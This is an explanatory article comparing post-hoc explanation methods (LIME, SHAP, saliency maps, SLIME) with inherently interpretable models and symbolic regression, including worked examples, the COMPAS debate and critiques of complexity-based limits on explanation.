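# Post-hoc explanation and inherently interpretable models: when a compact symbolic expression can replace a neural network

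## What is the difference between explaining a model and using one that can be read?

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns inputs into a prediction. For example, it might use a patient's age and blood pressure to predict the chance of a stroke within ten years. Training adjusts numbers in the function, called parameters, so that the predictions come close to the outcomes in past cases. A neural network is a model with many small units arranged in layers, where the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Two common curves are tanh, an S-shape that levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

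Even a small neural network, with one input, two layers of 100 units and one output, has 10,401 parameters, and large ones have billions. Someone can print out every parameter and still have no idea why the network's prediction for a particular patient was high.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box. Some models are too complicated for any person to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be. Others are proprietary, and their formulas may be simple. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its maker keeps the formula secret, although courts across the United States use it in bail and parole decisions. Publishing the formula would let outsiders check COMPAS, but publishing a deep network's parameters would help much less because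 they would still be hard to follow.

People have responded to this opacity in two ways. One is to leave the model as it is and explain it afterwards with a separate method, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Craven and Shavlik described an early method, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN queries a trained network and uses the answers to build a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a prediction. The network still makes the predictions, and the tree is for people to read. A simpler model that imitates the outputs of a more complex one is called a surrogate.

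The other response is to make the predictions with an inherently interpretable model, one whose form is constrained so that people can read how it reaches them. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, express the idea as a change in what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the data. Theirs minimises

average error + C × interpretability penalty

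where the penalty might be the number of input variables that the model uses, and the constant C sets how much accuracy, if any, the designer would give up to lower it. A designer can also impose a strict rule, for example that the predicted risk must never fall as blood pressure rises.

The right penalty depends on the field, and Rudin holds that interpretability can therefore have no all-purpose definition. A model for a table of patient records is easier to read if it uses four variables instead of forty. But the variables in a photograph are pixels, and a classifier that used only four of them would make no sense to anyone.

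*Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions of terms such as "interpretability" and "explanation" from thirteen works, and some of them conflict. Miller equates interpretability with explainability. Broniatowski reserves "explanation" for an accurate description of the mechanism behind an output, whereas Rudin uses it for a separate model that replicates most of a black box's behaviour, whether or not it works the same way.

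### Three claims about a formula

Suppose someone offers a short formula in place of a neural network. Its accuracy is how well it predicts the real outcome. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs agree with the network's. The formula is mechanistically faithful if it describes the computation the network performs, not only the network's outputs.

A toy example shows the difference. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first unit returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the second returns −x when x is negative and zero otherwise, so their sum is always the absolute value, |x|. Now suppose that the true outcome is x². Of the inputs −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the network is right at −1, 0 and 1, but at −0.5 and 0.5 it predicts 0.5 when the outcome is 0.25.

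The usual score for numerical predictions is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, give the standard formula:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is an outcome, ŷᵢ is the prediction for it and ȳ is the average outcome. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In the toy case, the squared errors add up to 0.125 and the squared distances from the average add up to 0.875, so the network scores 0.86. The same formula measures fidelity if we use the network's outputs instead of the outcomes. Three candidate replacements compare as follows.

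| Formula | Accuracy (R² against the outcome) | Fidelity (R² against the network) | Same steps as the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1.00 | 0.82 | no |
| √(x²) | 0.86 | 1.00 | no |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 0.86 | 1.00 | yes |

The first formula predicts more accurately than the network but doesn't reproduce the network's outputs exactly. The second matches the network's output for every number, but computes it by squaring and taking a square root, operations the network doesn't use.

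Saying that a formula can replace a neural network can mean three things. The first is that the formula predicts the world as well as the network does. Accuracy on new data tests this, even if the two disagree on individual cases. The second is fidelity, which means that the formula reproduces the network's outputs, including its mistakes. The third is that the formula computes its outputs in the same way as the network, and showing this requires looking inside the network. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, accuracy matters most when the explanation will make predictions in the model's place, while fidelity is enough when the aim is to explain what the black box does.

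A formula's accuracy is often weak evidence of its fidelity to the network, meaning how often the two give the same output. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right in 90 per cent of cases can disagree in 20 per cent of them, if their errors fall on different people. If the formula matches the network on every input checked, it is as accurate as the network on those inputs, but it may not be on others.

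That last limit is a good reason to care about mechanism. Olah trained a transcoder, a more readable replacement for a layer of a network, to imitate the absolute-value network on several inputs at once, and made one particular combination of inputs recur in 5 per cent of the training examples. The transcoder developed a component that responded to that one combination, which the network does not have. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and the network is tiny, but one example is enough to show that an imitation can match a network's outputs through a different mechanism, and the two may then give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

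Rudin gives a higher-stakes example, a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history without using race. Both variables correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that predicts from race could match most of the model's outputs. A judge who took the surrogate as a description of the model would wrongly believe that the model uses race.

In this literature, "faithful" can refer to an explanation's outputs or to its steps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses "behavioural faithfulness" to mean that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, and "explanatory faithfulness" to mean that the explanation's steps match the model's own mechanisms.

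A formula could satisfy all three claims and still misdescribe how the world works. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) imagine two models that match a phenomenon on every input, but only one shares its internal structure. Both are perfectly accurate and can have perfectly faithful explanations, so a scientist cannot use these scores to determine which has the right structure. Oh and Jin also describe real networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays partly by using the markers that label the left or right side of the image. The explanations correctly showed this. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, where the markers no longer correlated with the diagnosis. Recognising that the markers were irrelevant required knowledge of medicine and of where the images came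 from, which no explanation of the network could provide.

### Formulas as trees

A symbolic expression is a formula built from variables, constants and operators such as +, × and sin. Symbolic regression searches for an expression that fits data, without fixing the form of the formula in advance. When the data are the inputs and outputs of a trained network, or of one of its parts, this search is called symbolic distillation.

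Programs usually store an expression as a tree. The expression 0.24 + 1.76·tanh(x) looks like this:

```
     +
    / \
 0.24   ×
       / \
   1.76   tanh
            |
            x
```

Each operator, constant and variable is a node, and the branches below an operator lead to its inputs. Evaluation starts at the bottom of the tree. If x is 0.5, tanh gives 0.46, the multiplication gives 0.81 and the addition gives 1.05. The usual measure of complexity is the number of nodes, which here is six.

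This expression comes from *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 25 symbolic regression methods. It fits absorption measurements with an R² of 1.0. That score is less impressive than it sounds because the data set has only 14 rows, and the comparison held out a quarter of them for testing, which left three or four points. There is also no known law to check the expression against.

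The expression is also a neural network. It has one tanh unit, and the next layer multiplies that unit's output by 1.76 and adds 0.24. The network of 10,401 parameters could also be written as a single expression, whose tree would have about 90,000 nodes. A readable formula therefore differs in size and arrangement from a model that is a black box because of its complexity, and people can disagree about where to draw the line.

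Node counts are a rough guide to readability. The expression tanh(x) has two nodes, but the equivalent (e²ˣ − 1)/(e²ˣ + 1) has 13 if the exponential counts as a single operator, so the score depends on which operators the search may use. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes a search program, PySR, that counts nodes by default but lets users choose another measure. Cranmer's reason is that the simplest expression is the one its user finds easiest to interpret, and a function that particle physicists see every day may look very strange to someone who studies fluids.

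A longer expression can often fit the data a little better, so a search may return several candidates of different sizes. The Pareto front is the set of candidates for which no other candidate is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three expressions have 3, 6 and 9 nodes and R² scores of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.93. The first two are on the front, but the third is not, because the six-node expression is smaller and fits better. Choosing between the remaining two takes judgement, and Cranmer observes that the equation scientists adopt is often not the most accurate one.

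Noise, such as measurement error, makes the choice harder because the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, so no formula can predict every outcome exactly. Aldeia and colleagues included Edwin Hubble's measurements of the distances and speeds of galaxies, on which even the accepted law has an R² below 1. They warn that a more complex expression that scores higher on such data has often fitted the noise.

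### Reading a whole model, a part of it, or one prediction

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two ways a model can be readable. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The six-node expression is simulatable with a pocket calculator. A model is decomposable if a person can understand the meaning of each input, parameter and calculation separately. The standard example is a generalized additive model, which has a separate curve for each input, such as age or blood pressure, and adds up the values from those curves. Billa and colleagues class two modern versions as decomposable because anyone can look at the curve for age and see where the risk rises, even though the calculation as a whole is complex.

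Reading a model part by part can be misleading. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but each weight depends on which other inputs are included, so it may not show how strongly its own input bears on the outcome. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. No family of models is guaranteed to be readable, either. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

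Post-hoc explanations differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, as TREPAN's decision tree tries to do. A local explanation covers a single prediction or the inputs close to it, and the widely used methods LIME and SHAP are local in this sense. For the absolute-value network, the formula "output = x" is a perfect local surrogate near x = 0.5, with fewer parts than the network and no errors. At x = −0.5, however, the formula gives −0.5 and the network gives 0.5.

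## How do post-hoc explanations work, and where do they mislead?

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time by giving each input, or feature, a number called its attribution. For example, if a bank's model estimates an applicant's chance of repaying a loan at 0.8, the explanation might give income +0.2 and existing debt −0.1. The two methods compute these numbers differently, so an attribution of +0.2 from one doesn't mean the same as +0.2 from the other.

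### LIME: a line fitted near one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means the method uses only the black box's outputs, so it works on any model that can be run repeatedly. LIME explains the prediction for an input x in five steps.

1. Describe x in parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
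2. Make many altered copies of x by removing a random selection of the parts, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches. For a table of numbers, the copies can have slightly different values instead.
3. Run the black box f on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ sets how fast the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model g that matches the black box's outputs on the copies, with the nearest copies counting most.

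In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts are still present in the copy. The sum measures how badly g imitates the black box near x. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any g that uses more than K words, which is the same as a limit of K words. The attributions are the weights in g.

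"Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94 per cent of unseen posts right. For one post, LIME gave large attributions to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set that its accuracy score didn't show.

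The result depends on what counts as near. For example, the network from the first section that computes the absolute value of x outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5. If all the copies used to explain this output are positive, the fitted line has a slope of 1, which is correct. If the copies are spread evenly from −1 to 2 and weighted equally, the best line has a slope of 0.48 and predicts 0.83 instead of 0.5.

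A narrower neighbourhood doesn't always help. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model curves sharply even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The choice of parts can also rule out a useful explanation. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone is in every patch.

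The copies are also generated at random, so two runs can give different attributions for the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because of the distance weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes that and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### SHAP: sharing a prediction among the features

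*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the difference between the model's prediction for x and a baseline prediction as the winnings.

The calculation starts with no features present and adds them one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. The change usually depends on which features are already there, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. For feature i the result is

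φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in output from adding i to S.

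Most models can't run with missing inputs, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction over all cases that share the known values of the features in S. Computing this for every S is slow, since 20 features already have more than a million subsets. Software usually samples some of the subsets and fills in the missing features with values from the training data, as if the features were independent.

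SHAP owes much of its standing to a theorem. Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the attributions and the baseline prediction add up to the model's prediction.
- **Missingness:** an absent feature gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't fall.

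Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values have all three properties. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem takes v as given. Two analysts who fill in absent features differently will get different attributions, each the unique solution for its own v.

For images, many people use saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly it affects the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly.

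### A product at one point

A two-variable model is enough to compare the methods. Suppose f = x₁·x₂, the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 6.

Since x₂ is 3, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3. Raising x₂ by 0.1 raises it by 0.2. The local slopes are therefore 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. With enough copies scattered evenly around the point, LIME finds the same slopes, and its surrogate is

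g = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6

At (2.1, 3.1) this gives 6.5, and the model gives 6.51.

The Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If x₁ is added first, the output stays at 0, since f(0, 0) = f(2, 0) = 0, and then rises to f(2, 3) = 6 when x₂ is added, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 6. In the other order, x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets 0. The averages are 3 and 3, which add up to the output.

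The Shapley value of x₁ can differ from the drop in the model's output when x₁ is removed. The table compares the Shapley values and the local line's predictions with how the output actually changes when features are set to zero.

| Change | Model's output | Local line | 6 minus the Shapley values removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove x₁: (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Remove x₂: (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Remove both: (0, 0) | 0 | −6 | 0 |

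Under the Shapley reading, the output without x₁ should be 3, but the model returns 0. The Shapley values are correct as averages over two orders, but x₁ does not contribute 3 in either order. The local line gives the right output when either variable is removed alone, because a product is linear in one variable when the other is fixed, but it fails when both change a lot.

LIME's own four on/off copies, with outputs 6, 0, 0 and 0, give a result in between. If the copies have equal weight, the fitted attributions are 3 and 3, but the surrogate outputs 4.5 instead of 6 when both features are present. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns the exact Shapley values if the complexity penalty is zero and a copy with k of the M features present has the weight (M − 1) / [(M choose k) · k · (M − k)]. That weight is infinite when all the features are present or none are, which forces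 the surrogate to match the model in those two cases.

The ranking of the features isn't stable either. The slope is larger for x₁, but the Shapley values are equal. Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) makes the Shapley values 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first.

Neither pair of numbers is enough to tell that the model multiplies its inputs. A different model, 1.5x₁ + x₂, also outputs 6 at (2, 3) and has Shapley values of 3 and 3 from a baseline of (0, 0), but it returns 3 when x₁ is set to 0, while x₁·x₂ returns 0. Someone who collected slopes at many points might notice that the slope for x₁ always equals x₂ and guess the rule, but one explanation isn't enough. The local line meant to simplify the model has nine nodes, compared with three in the formula x₁·x₂ itself.

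### What a close match can hide

Rudin objects to explanations like these even when they imitate the black box well. One objection is that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time disagrees with it on about 100 of every 1,000 defendants. Anyone who can run both models can identify those defendants, but the surrogate can't explain their results. For the other 900, the two results agree, but the surrogate may have used different features from the model, like the one in the first section that predicted from race.

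That objection is the more serious one, and Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret score for predicting re-arrest. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American news organisation ProPublica, describes a regression on the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression used race, sex, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, re-arrest within two years and age band (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45) to predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant above low risk. The weight for black defendants was 0.477, which ProPublica interpreted to mean that they were 45 per cent more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score.

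ProPublica built the regression to test for racial disparity and did not present it as the formula COMPAS uses. It also reported that race is not among the 137 questions used to produce the scores. Rudin nevertheless calls the regression a linear explanation model, and objects that ProPublica used it to claim that COMPAS itself depends on race.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out part of the real COMPAS formula. The guide from Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, describes a weighted sum in which the score falls by the same amount for every year of age. Under that formula, the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belong to people with no criminal record, would lie on a straight line. Instead, the lowest general scores fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

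They then subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the best model's typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506, and reduced the error of the other three by 0.010 or less. Each kind of model was almost as accurate without race, so a good fit from a surrogate that includes race is poor evidence that COMPAS uses race.

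Age could account for some of ProPublica's result. Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger than white ones. ProPublica grouped people aged 26 and 44 together in its middle age band, although their scores differ by about 0.74 on the reconstructed curve. If black defendants are also younger within the bands, the weight for race will include part of the effect of age.

The reconstruction is uncertain. Rudin, Wang and Coker had none of the questionnaire answers on education, work and drug use, which also feed into the scores and may be related to race. In their journal version (2020), they conclude only that any link between race and the score could run entirely through age and criminal record, and say that outsiders cannot verify this. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that Northpointe, in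 its reply, called its published equation an informal description and said that the guide was not the place to discuss how variables are transformed. This supports the researchers' view that age may enter the score along a curve.

ProPublica's other main finding compares scores with outcomes, so it doesn't depend on the regression or on which variables COMPAS uses. Among people who were not re-arrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. A score can produce a racial disparity without race as an input, so a surrogate's weight for race is the wrong evidence for claiming that COMPAS uses race, and it isn't needed to show the disparity.

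Rudin also objects that saliency maps show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses that part. In one example, the map of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky is almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a transverse flute. Maps tend to highlight edges, and the edges are in the same place whichever label the map is for. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which looks convincing even if the map for a wrong label would look identical. Rudin would rather call all such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

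### When attributions do no better than guessing

The x₁·x₂ example may show only the danger of reading SHAP values carelessly, and a careful user could still learn something from them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied mathematically whether a user who sees only the attributions can tell which of two ways a model behaves near an input, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower this applicant's predicted chance of getting the loan.

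The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would give it. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

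The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so ones of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

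Under these assumptions, any rule that goes from the attribution to a verdict satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports the first. Both are worst-case values over all the models in the class. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, for a total of 1, so no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

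An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the model's output is 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 1. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 1, whatever the output does in between. One such model is f = x, which rises steadily. Another could climb to 2 at x = 0.5 and then fall, passing through 1 at x = 1. Increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, but the attribution is the same for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both.

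People do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment changes patients' survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values were not enough to support this conclusion, though it may still be true.

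A worst case over all possible models might have little to do with the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images, with ten networks for each. They tested whether attribution methods could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked the answers by running the network on nearby inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, where the trained networks may be fairly simple, but no method clearly beat chance on images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, though the experiments covered only two of the questions someone might ask of an attribution. All of these methods describe linear models correctly.

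The proposed remedy is to define the question exactly and then answer it by running the model. Running the model at (0, 3) shows what happens to x₁·x₂ without x₁. Running it at random values of a feature shows whether the output responds to that feature.

They also work out how many runs this takes. Suppose that the output can never change by more than L times the change in the input, and that the user wants to detect an effect of size ε when a feature moves by up to δ. With n random runs, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

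1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five runs find the effect 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed, however, grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting the effect just over 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is practical for one precise question, but not for every question about a large network.

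### SLIME: a formula in place of the line

Direct queries answer individual questions but don't describe the model as a whole. Another response to LIME's failures is to keep the local surrogate without requiring it to be linear. *Intepretable Local Explanations Through Genetic Programming* (2024) evolves small programs as surrogates and reports fidelity comparable to the best existing methods, with fewer features in each explanation. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu use regression splines, which are curves made of joined pieces.

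SLIME, which Fong and Motani proposed in 2025, uses symbolic regression. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe a version that searches for the expression s with the smallest value of

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − s(z))² + M · Σ (f(u) − s(u))²

The first sum is LIME's, over artificial points z scattered around the input. The second is over the input's nearest neighbours u in the real data, and the weight M (not the number of features here) sets how much they count. Including real neighbours keeps the search from fitting only combinations of values that never occur. Both sums use the network's output f as the target, so SLIME optimizes fidelity to the network, not accuracy.

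For the product at (2, 3), a search that can use multiplication could return x₁·x₂. That expression matches the function at any distance from the point, and it shows how the two variables interact, which slopes and Shapley values cannot show.

Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight data sets, six for classification and two for regression. They trained a small network on each and picked five inputs at random. At each input they fitted both surrogates and compared them with the network on 500 new points nearby.

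For 11 of the 30 inputs from the classification data sets, LIME's surrogate chose the same category as the network on fewer than half of the nearby points, compared with two inputs for SLIME's. On all ten regression inputs, SLIME had the higher R², calculated with more weight on nearby points. LIME's R² was below zero on nine of the ten, meaning it did worse than always predicting the network's average output in the area. At one input from the California Housing data, LIME's R² was −74 and SLIME's was 0.21.

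Scores that low suggest that LIME's use of a straight line was not the only problem. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its library's default settings, and some of the gap may come from the neighbourhood those settings imply. A fairer comparison of linear fits and formulas would fit both to the same points with the same weights.

SLIME's own results are uneven. Its R² was also below zero at four of the ten inputs. LIME did better on some measures at a few inputs, including one in the Adult data set where it matched the network's probabilities almost exactly and SLIME did not. At one input from the German Credit data, SLIME reproduced the network's probabilities at the input itself but chose the same category as the network for only 5 per cent of the points around it, so a user who checked the fit only at that input would have missed the problem.

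More faithful formulas also tend to be longer. For California Housing, the shortest of the five formulas, −0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅, has about ten nodes and an R² of −0.17. The most accurate has an R² of 0.81, but it has about 28 nodes and combines five of the eight variables. One formula for the Adult data combines nine variables in nested brackets. LIME's list of weights may be wrong, but people can read it at a glance.

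A local formula can therefore avoid the error of fitting a straight line to a curve or a product. It still covers only one neighbourhood, and the next input needs a new search, which may return a formula of a quite different shape. It also doesn't address Rudin's objection about features. If someone fitted SLIME to COMPAS scores with race among the variables, the objective would allow the search to use race as a stand-in for age or for an unrecorded questionnaire answer, as long as the outputs matched.

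## How much must an explanation shorter than the model leave out?

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can never match its black box completely. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original, which would itself be interpretable.

However, two programs can give the same output for every input and still differ greatly in length. The two-unit network from the first section computes |x|. If we replace each unit with 166,666 copies and divide the weights on their outputs by 166,666, the network has about a million parameters but still outputs |x| for every x. The two-node expression |x| therefore explains the larger network's outputs perfectly.

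Whether a neural network has a short, exact explanation depends on how far its function can be compressed. Rudin is right that anyone who has such an expression can discard the network, but this doesn't show that the expression is impossible. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes models that people can read, which serve as their own faithful and simple explanations, from models too complex to do so, for which faithfulness and simplicity start to conflict.

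The number of parameters in a network doesn't determine how much a shorter explanation must leave out, because parameters can repeat. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) translates computer programs into networks, and each loop in a program becomes a run of repeated layers. A seven-layer network might use one set of parameters once, another twice and a third four times. Listing the three sets and how many times each repeats would then specify every parameter.

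### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. The small and the enlarged |x| networks have the same complexity because they compute the same function. The definition also applies to text. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of "01" written a million times in a row. The text has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it.

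A function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for one particular network would give that network a complexity of a few bits. By the invariance theorem, switching languages changes the complexity by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant may be many thousands of bits, which hardly matters for a function that needs a billion bits but is far more than the few dozen bits a six-node formula takes. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore too coarse to determine which of two short formulas is simpler.

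Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, which means that no program can work it out for every function or text. If such a program existed, a few extra lines would let it go through all possible texts in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. But the whole program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the complexity of the text it printed would be below a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

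Researchers can still find an upper limit on the complexity, because it is no greater than the length of any program that computes the function. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes a common substitute for the exact complexity when a network has yes-or-no inputs. The researcher runs the network on every input, rounds each output to 0 or 1, and measures the resulting sequence with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when patterns repeat. A low score shows that the function is compressible, but a high score does not rule out a short program. The digits of π, for example, look patternless to this method although a short program can print them.

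Finding a short formula that provably matches the network settles whether one exists, but failing to find one doesn't.

Some evidence suggests that networks are biased towards simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites several studies that reported a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and one that designed networks with special activations to produce the opposite bias. But a function can be simple compared with the others a network could have learned and still be much too long to read.

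### What an exact match requires

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to derive limits on explanation. Its central result, the complexity gap theorem, is that an explanation whose complexity is lower than the model's by more than a constant must differ from the model in its output for at least one input.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition. If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. The complexity of f could then be no greater than that of g, which contradicts the assumption.

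Rao concludes that no representation simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly. This is true only if "the model itself" means the shortest program that computes the model's function. If it means the network as built, the million-parameter network for |x| is a counterexample.

The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation and the model differ in at least one case, however much more complex the model is. For example, a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.07 billion possible input combinations. Suppose it follows a short rule except on 65,000 combinations chosen at random, where it gives the opposite answer. Specifying those combinations takes about a million bits, so the model's shortest program is almost certainly about a million bits longer than the rule. Yet the rule agrees with the model on 99.994 per cent of combinations.

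Rao tries to infer the size of a difference from its existence. The lower limit on the worst error is the smallest possible distance between a correct output and any other output. For a yes-or-no model, this means that some answer is wrong, which the gap theorem already established. For a model that outputs real numbers, the limit is zero because another number can be arbitrarily close to the correct one.

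Several of Rao's further results don't follow from their proofs:

- **Average error.** Rao states that any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero. But some inputs may never occur. If a model is complicated only for negative ages, a shorter formula can match it on every real person.
- **Smooth functions.** Rao gives a minimum error for every function whose output changes at a limited rate. A constant function is one of these, and a very short program reproduces it exactly.
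- **Local explanations.** Rao claims that their length grows only with the logarithm of the size of the neighbourhood. The proof divides a large neighbourhood into smaller regions and returns a stored value for each, but it doesn't count the space needed to store those values.

A random function answers yes or no to each input as if by a coin toss. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a table of all the answers takes 1,048,576 bits. Rao's proof shows that almost any program up to about 18 per cent of that length, or 189,000 bits, is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Some functions therefore have no short explanation that is even roughly right. Rao claims the same result for all lengths below the table's, but a program could store the correct answers for 60 per cent of the inputs and answer "no" to the rest, which would make it right about 80 per cent of the time. A network that predicts well on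 new cases has not learned a random function, because a random function's past answers give no information about new ones.

Rao also considers how long an explanation might need to be if small errors are allowed. Suppose that every input lies between 0 and 1, that the outputs at any two points in the input space differ by no more than the distance between the points, and that errors of up to 0.1 are acceptable. One can then divide the input space into small cubes and store one output for each, which takes 64 cubes for two inputs and about 1.1 trillion for ten. The calculation shows that this many stored values are enough, but not that they are necessary. For example, the average of ten inputs meets the same conditions and can be written in one line. This growth therefore can't by itself establish that models with many inputs are hard to explain, although Rao treats it as the reason.

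The same method needs fewer cubes if the data occupy only a small part of the space. Rao gives the example of data with 1,000 variables that lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. The number of stored values then grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000, but there may still be far too many to read.

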